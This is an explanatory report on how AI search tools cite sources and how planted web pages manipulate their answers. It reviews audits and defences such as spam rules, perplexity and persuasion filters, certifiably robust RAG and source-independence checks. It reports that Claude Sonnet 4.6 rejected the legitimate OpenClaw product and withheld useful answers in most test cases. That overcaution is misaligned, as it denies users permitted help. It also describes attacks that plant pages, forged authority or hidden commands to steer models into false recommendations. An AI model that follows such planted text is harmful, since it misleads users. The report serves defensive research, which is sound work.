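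The results are easier to reconcile when the comparison covers the same part of the page. In Xu and colleagues' data, AI Overviews had more credible sources than the full page of results, but their advantage disappeared against the top five results, which people are most likely to read. Google's first result was slightly more credible than the AI's sources.

A credible source can also become unreliable later. Journals retract articles because of serious errors or fraud, but copies and old references remain online. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They asked each tool five questions about each of 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited and five recent ones. They began with two questions about the article's topic, then asked for a summary, and finally asked whether and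 why the journal had retracted it.

| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct (of 15) | Articles included in a topic overview without a warning (of 15) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

The bottom three tools are the ones marketed specifically for research. The standard was strict, since one wrong answer out of five was enough to fail. The researchers also counted phrases such as "heavily criticized" as wrong if the tool didn't mention the retraction. ChatGPT may have had an advantage because ChatGPT 4 chose the keywords for the topic questions. Even so, the second column shows a problem that a test of citation support would miss, because a summary can match a retracted article perfectly.

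### What can be compared across years

Citations may have improved since 2023, but it's unclear from the main audits by how much. Liu and colleagues measured a recall of 51.5% in 2023 by judging whole sentences, while Xu and colleagues found support for 89% of claims in 2026 after splitting sentences into separate claims. These figures aren't directly comparable. If a sentence contains three claims, each with an independent 89% chance of support, the whole sentence is fully supported only about 70% of the time.

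The 2023 study also required the citations attached to a sentence to support it, used human judges, and didn't include any Google product. Any of these differences could change the result by many points.

The BBC's repeated review of answers to news questions is better evidence. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. This suggests that the tools improved, though the second round used their free versions and the figures include problems other than citation errors.

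Oumi ran its test twice, once when Gemini 2 wrote the AI Overviews and again after Google switched to Gemini 3. On the 158 questions it could compare, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported by their citations fell from 52% to 38%.

The Decoder reported that the links failed to verify 56% of Gemini 3's correct answers, up from 37%. In Webb's account, those figures are shares of all answers, so the equivalent shares of correct answers would be about 60% and 42%.

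The most recent of these audits, Agnoli and colleagues' test from September 2026, covers only AI Overviews. The figures for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity date from 2025 or earlier, so they don't describe products that now run on models such as GPT-6.

### How often people open the links

Most people seem to accept an AI answer without opening its sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, Press Gazette, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The figure is self-reported, and someone who clicks occasionally could still leave most answers unchecked.

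Agnoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study as evidence that people who get a Google AI Overview are less likely to click on ordinary results and rarely check the overview against its sources. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which AI Overviews led to a 33% increase in the number of searches that ended without a click, but users were no more satisfied.

Opening one link is also a weak check on a whole answer. By Xu and colleagues' figures, someone who picks a random claim in an AI Overview and looks for it in the cited pages would find a problem only about one time in nine. After a few successful checks, they might reasonably decide that the citations are sound, although most overviews contain at least one unsupported claim.

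Links can make an answer more persuasive even if nobody opens them. Agnoli and colleagues cite research in which people trusted answers more when they included citations. In a BBC survey described in the EBU's report, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately.

### When a citation supports a false claim

Better citations don't necessarily mean better answers. Agnoli and colleagues graded AI Overviews against criteria physicians had written for each question. They found essentially no relationship between how well an overview's citations supported it and how accurate and complete it was (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points, compared with 39.2% for those with them.

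The researchers offer three possible reasons. The cited pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus. Gemini may rely mainly on what it learned in training. Or the system may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it. In the last two cases, readers could learn little from the links about what shaped the answer, and removing a bad page from the sources might not change it. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations because they didn't compare the overviews with answers Gemini wrote without searching.

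An accurate citation doesn't protect the reader if someone has planted the cited page. Co-STORM and OmniThink each produced a report recommending the invented restaurant Sol Azteca. Co-STORM cited the altered Reddit post, which supported the recommendation, while OmniThink cited two real restaurants, whose websites presumably don't mention Sol Azteca. Co-STORM's citation would pass an audit of citation precision and OmniThink's would fail, although both reports made the same false recommendation.

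Manipulation could even raise a tool's score if Liu and colleagues are right that copying makes citations more precise. Someone who plants a page can state the desired claim in one clear sentence that a model can easily copy.

The link can still help a careful reader by showing who is making the claim. Anyone who opened Germain's article would see that a journalist had ranked himself first on his own website. But a scammer can hide their connection to a claim by posting on a forum under an invented name or by hacking a university's site. The reader would then need a second, independent source, which the models in Bi and colleagues' study rarely searched for.

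## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Blocking every site where the public can post would have kept the invented restaurant Sol Azteca out of Co-STORM's report, but it would also have excluded every honest restaurant tip on Reddit. Most defences against planted pages likewise stop more manipulation by discarding more honest text or by running a model many more times for each question.

Companies can act at any stage, from the index to the finished answer. The strongest laboratory results come from filters that discard suspicious pages before the model writes its answer. Some of these filters have a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only if genuine pages well outnumber planted ones, and in a data void they often don't.

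### Spam rules

On May 15, 2026, Google extended its definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The old definition covered techniques for deceiving users or manipulating search systems "into ranking content highly", according to Search Engine Land. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results, which also makes the AI model less likely to receive its pages. Google finds violations with automated systems and some human review. Since April 2026, it may also penalize a site after a user reports it, according to Google's *Latest documentation updates*.

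Google doesn't treat all GEO as spam. On the same day, it announced a guide to appearing in its AI features (Google, 2026). The guide recommends original content and corrects what Google considers myths about GEO.

The new wording may not have changed much in practice. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google says it only clarifies rules the company already enforced. Google released another spam update in August, but five months after the May change, an AI Overview still repeated the false accusation against James Talarico. Ranking systems can help, though. Google's answers mostly omitted the partisan sites posing as local newspapers that ChatGPT cited.

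Planted comments are a harder case. Google generally presumes that a page, even a new one, matches the quality of the rest of its site, which helps anyone who adds text to a respected site. A separate policy covers outside material that a site hosts mainly to help that material rank better, such as a casino page on a medical site, but it exempts forums and comment sections. A fake weedkiller review on Reddit could still count as spam under Google's general definition of spam, but Google would have to recognize the review as fake. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reports that Google denies giving Reddit preference.

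Microsoft and DuckDuckGo have described their own efforts in more general terms.

### Blocking or preferring sites

Zhang and colleagues tested the bluntest defence by removing Reddit, Wikipedia and six other public platforms from Co-STORM's search results. This blocks text planted on those platforms, but not text planted on another forum or a hacked site.

Co-STORM didn't search for replacements, so it retrieved an average of 10.2 pages per question, down from 12.5. The average quality score, assigned by a language model, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although the paper's abstract says that blocking makes reports worse. The researchers say this score mostly reflects how well the model writes and could miss the loss of first-hand experience. If so, the test can't show how much worse the reports became.

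A company can also favor chosen sites. For example, OpenAI's business customers can restrict a search to them. Google lets users pick "preferred sources" and began extending this feature to AI Overviews and its chatbot-like AI Mode in May 2026.

The main objection to lists of trusted sites is that they favor large publishers, because those are the ones that already have ratings. Only about half the sources in Grossman and colleagues' test on US politicians had credibility ratings. A tool that accepted only rated sites would exclude the other half, including any new local newspaper or specialist blog. It would also have found little about Dustin Lloyd, the Missouri candidate whose own website gave chatbots most of their information about his policies. Many reputable publishers also bar AI crawlers, so the tool would be unable to read some of the sites on the list.

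The objection is strong, but the Kalamazoo Beacon also looked like a new local newspaper, and a tool that accepts every unfamiliar site will accept sites like it too. A list makes most sense for questions where mistakes are dangerous and good sources are plentiful, such as drug doses. Even then it doesn't give complete protection, because scammers have put fake phone numbers on hacked government and university sites.

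A less drastic approach could follow Google's rules for the European Economic Area, under which Google may treat outside material on a well-known site as separate from that site and rank it on its own merits. This makes it harder to borrow a large publisher's reputation, and it doesn't exclude small publishers, but it gives new sites no reputation of their own.

### Filtering the retrieved text

Software can also check each page or snippet before the model uses it. A cheap method is to measure perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model:

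perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ))

Here *N* is the number of tokens and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. Garbled text has high perplexity, so the method catches some older attacks that used nonsense strings.

Zhang and colleagues tested three detectors of this kind on 300 snippets containing planted text and 300 ordinary ones of similar length. They measured how often each detector would rank a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. The best did so 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and only by treating fluent text as suspicious. The planted text was smoother than what people write on forums, so a filter that removed odd-sounding text would remove honest comments first.

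Asking a language model to judge each snippet is more flexible but requires more model calls. The researchers estimated that it would add 7% to 11% if the agent checked only public platforms, and 33% to 61% if it checked everything. They didn't measure how many planted snippets the model would catch.

Yu and colleagues did measure detection with SCI-Defense, which looks for persuasive writing. A language model scores each product listing or web page from 0 to 1 on the researchers' five persuasive devices, such as attacks on rivals. The system combines the scores like this:

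S = max(Σ wⱼsⱼ, b(m))

b(m) = 0.5 + 0.6(m − 0.65) if m ≥ 0.65, and 0 otherwise

The sⱼ are the five scores, the wⱼ are fixed weights and *m* is the highest score. The system flags a page if *S* reaches 0.55. A page that scores 0.8 on one device gets at least 0.59, so one forceful device is enough to flag it, while a highest score of 0.7 gives only 0.53. The system moves flagged pages to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason, so a seller could appeal.

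SCI-Defense caught 89.6% of attacks imitating step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those imitating customer reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. Two simpler defences, applied to every listing, blocked about as many attacks in a smaller test but did more harm to honest sellers.

| | Rewrite every listing | Cut every listing to 500 characters | SCI-Defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attacks blocked | 98 of 105 | 104 of 105 | 104 of 105 |
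| Honest listings altered or demoted | 100% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Honest listings pushed out of the top three | 4.0% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Extra model calls to rank ten listings | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If manipulation is rare, even a 1.2% error rate can mean that most flagged sellers are honest. Suppose one listing in 100 is manipulated and SCI-Defense catches 93% of those. Of every 10,000 listings, it would correctly flag 93 and wrongly flag about 119.

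SCI-Defense was weaker on web pages than on Amazon products, catching 50% of the reasoning attacks and 77% of the review attacks. It caught almost none of the texts that listed every possible use for a product, and few that added made-up statistics. It doesn't check whether a claim is true, so a false claim written in a calm tone can pass. The same model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the pages and judged them, which may have made detection easier. The researchers' affiliations include TopCited.ai, which already uses the system.

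### Filters with a guarantee

A filter that stops every attack in a test may fail against a new one, so some researchers have designed filters that provably limit what an attacker can do, whatever the planted pages contain. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first such filter for retrieval-augmented generation. The system splits the retrieved passages into groups and gets an answer from each group, so a single bad passage can spoil only one answer. It then combines the answers in a way that limits each one's influence.

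Their main tests allowed one bad passage in ten. On questions about current events, the system got 71% right without an attack, and the researchers could guarantee a correct answer to 38% under any attack within that limit.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, adapted the idea to web search. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question separately from each page.
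2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks contradictions.
3. Software finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If sets tie, it prefers higher-ranked pages.
4. The model writes the final answer from that set.

In the researchers' example, two of five pages are bad. Two sets of three pages contain no contradictions: pages 1, 2 and 3, and pages 1, 2 and 5. The software chooses the first set because page 3 ranks above page 5.

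The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy on two sets of questions when one of ten pages contained commands meant to hijack the answer.

| Questions and method | No attack | Bad page ranked first | Bad page ranked tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current events, no defense | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| Current events, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Google searches, no defense | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
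| Google searches, ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

The defence barely reduced accuracy, but it requires ten separate answers and up to 45 comparisons before the model writes the final answer. Commands hidden in pages rarely work on newer models. The researchers say that planted false statements gave similar results.

The theorem's guarantee applies when at most one in five pages is bad, or two of ten. If the contradiction checker never made a mistake, the method would work whenever fewer than half were bad, or up to four of ten. SearchGEO's most successful attack planted three of ten, so the guarantee would cover it only if the checker were perfect.

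If each of ten pages had an independent chance *p* of being bad, the probability of staying within the theorem's limit would be:

P(at most 2 bad) = Σ C(10, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ⁱ, for i = 0, 1, 2

C(10, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* pages from ten. The formula gives 93% when *p* is 10%, but 38% when *p* is 30%. Real attackers don't spread their pages evenly. They can pick a narrow question and supply most of the pages about it, so an average across all searches would be a poor guide to the searches they target.

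Even with few bad pages, the theorem guarantees a high chance of success only when the number of pages is "large enough", so it doesn't give a firm figure for ten. It also assumes that honest pages rarely seem to contradict each other. With eight honest pages, the chance that the checker mistakes two honest answers for a contradiction would have to be below about 6%.

That may be realistic for a question with one right answer, but not for "Which weedkiller should I buy?" Seven honest pages might each recommend a different product, while three planted pages all recommend the same one. If the checker treats different recommendations as contradictions, the planted pages form the largest consistent set, and the filter keeps them.

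Data voids cause a similar problem. In its experiments, ReliabilityRAG removed pages with no useful information about the question before checking the rest for contradictions. If nine pages don't mention an invented product and one planted page praises it, only that page remains. Xiang and colleagues accept that no method can solve this from the pages alone, because useful honest pages have to outnumber bad ones.

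Newer filters have related limits. *RAGSentinel* (2026) also assumes that most retrieved documents are legitimate, and *PRA-RAG* (2026) used one bad passage in eight as its standard test. *GuardRAG* (2026) looks for suspicious clusters, so it can miss a few planted pages that don't form a clear cluster. It may also discard legitimate pages because they agree with each other.

### Checking whether sources are independent

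A tool could also check whether pages that agree got their information separately. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) gives a strict definition of independence. Trace two claims back to their original sources, keep only the acceptable ones, and call the resulting sets R₁ and R₂. The claims count as independent only if neither set is empty and the sets have nothing in common:

R₁ ≠ ∅, R₂ ≠ ∅ and R₁ ∩ R₂ = ∅

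Three gardening sites that praise a weedkiller on the strength of one press release therefore count as a single source.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether language models are more likely to accept a claim when they see copies of the same report. Microsoft's small phi4 model accepted 21% of false claims about invented people after one news report, and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. But in SearchGEO, repeating a page barely helped the attacker. The outlets' names may explain some of the difference, since another small model, Llama 3.2, accepted 71% of the claims when three outlets carried the same text but none when all three copies came from one outlet.

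The researchers then grouped reports that seemed to copy each other and showed the model only one from each group. In a simulation with 15,084 real news articles, some carrying inserted claims, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims without grouping. Grouping cut this to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewritten copies and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 to 10 percentage points across the two models tested.

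This test used news reports, not an AI search tool. The method for spotting rewrites recognized only 17% of real articles that shared a source but weren't close copies. It also can't detect separate sites that coordinate without copying each other, which is close to what SearchGEO's fake reviewers did.

Models may also ignore signs that several pages share a source. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave models five pages about an invented subject, all traceable to one weak source, such as an anonymous guess. GPT-4o mini presented the claim as established fact in 96% of cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did.

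GPT-4o mini still presented 22 of 30 claims as fact when given a map of which page cited which, but none when told plainly that the evidence was weak. In a larger test, four cheaper OpenAI models that received correct verdicts rejected all 400 weak claims and accepted all 384 well-supported ones.

A tool could use one model to check the sources and another to write, though this adds a step. The writing model must receive the verdict in a clear form. GPT-4o judged 97 of 100 weak cases correctly, but when it passed on only a written summary, 76 of the 100 final answers still called the claim established. Attaching its verdict as a label reduced this to 3.

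The pages in that test revealed where their claims came from. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that people who want to look independent can hide or falsify their sources. Even pages with different known sources may share one that nobody recorded.

### Warning the model, or making it more skeptical

A developer can also instruct the model to be careful. Chen and colleagues added a prompt instructing models to scrutinize sources, compare their claims and watch for hidden commands. Separately, they ran the same models in the default setup of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents. The table shows SearchGEO's overall attack success rates.

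| Model | No defense | Warning in the prompt | OpenClaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The warning prevented between a fifth and two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and it requires little more than extra text in the prompt. The OpenClaw framework helped two of the models but made Gemini much more vulnerable to forged authority, raising that attack's success rate from 27.3% to about 59%. The researchers didn't identify which part of the framework was responsible. A developer therefore has to test the model and the framework together.

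The choice of model made a bigger difference than the warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed a target in SearchGEO's main test, even without a special prompt. Developers may be able to train other models to be this skeptical of false evidence, as they seem to have done for hidden commands, but Chen and colleagues didn't test such training.

Skepticism can also keep a model from giving useful answers. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 about add-on skills for OpenClaw, using real search results with no planted pages. It gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it rejected either OpenClaw, which is a legitimate product, or the idea of getting skills for it. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten well, but the planted skills had also deceived it.

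Claude's caution seemed to depend on the stakes. In four cases the researchers changed the task to one that only reads information, such as summarizing flight prices instead of booking flights. Claude then stopped rejecting OpenClaw, but still withheld a useful answer 75% of the time. It didn't wrongly reject any of eight ordinary developer tools, so the wrongful rejections may be specific to a few products.

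LaunderBench found a milder version of this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never presented a weakly sourced claim as established, but it accepted only 79% of the well-supported ones, compared with 92% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 96% for GPT-5.5. A model that doesn't accept well-supported claims about unfamiliar products can be as big an obstacle to a new company as a list of trusted sites.

Chen and colleagues also warn that customers on cheaper plans may unknowingly get models that are easier to manipulate. They argue that companies should offer basic source checks on every plan.

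### Checking the finished answer

A final check could look for signs of manipulation in the answer itself, but one added recommendation changes too little of a report to stand out. Zhang and colleagues compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. These pairs were more alike than pairs of clean reports on different questions about the same topic. For Co-STORM, the average similarities were 0.86 and 0.72, on a scale where 1 means identical. A real system also wouldn't normally have a clean version to compare with.

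Asking a model to review its own answer isn't reliable. In SearchGEO's consumer technology questions, models gave their own manipulated answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1. A separate model that wasn't told whether an attack had taken place gave the same answers 0.30. It gave 0.75 to answers that attacks had failed to manipulate, so a separate reviewer may be worth the extra model call. But the reviewer was GPT-5.4 mini, which had also written the planted pages, and the researchers didn't test how many good answers this check would block.

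### Legal duties in the European Union

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search feature, according to Search Engine Journal.

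OpenAI must now assess and reduce the "systemic" risks its service creates. PPC Land reports that these include risks to elections, public security and users' health. OpenAI must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year and share data with regulators and approved researchers.

These extra duties don't bind OpenAI yet. PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December 2026, while Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* puts it in January 2027. Google Search and Bing have had the same duties since 2023. The law's lighter, general rules for search engines already cover ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that OpenAI and the Commission have treated those rules as applying since 2024.

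The law concerns risks to society, so one false answer about a weedkiller wouldn't necessarily break it. It also leaves companies considerable freedom to choose their defences. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, and they expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervision.
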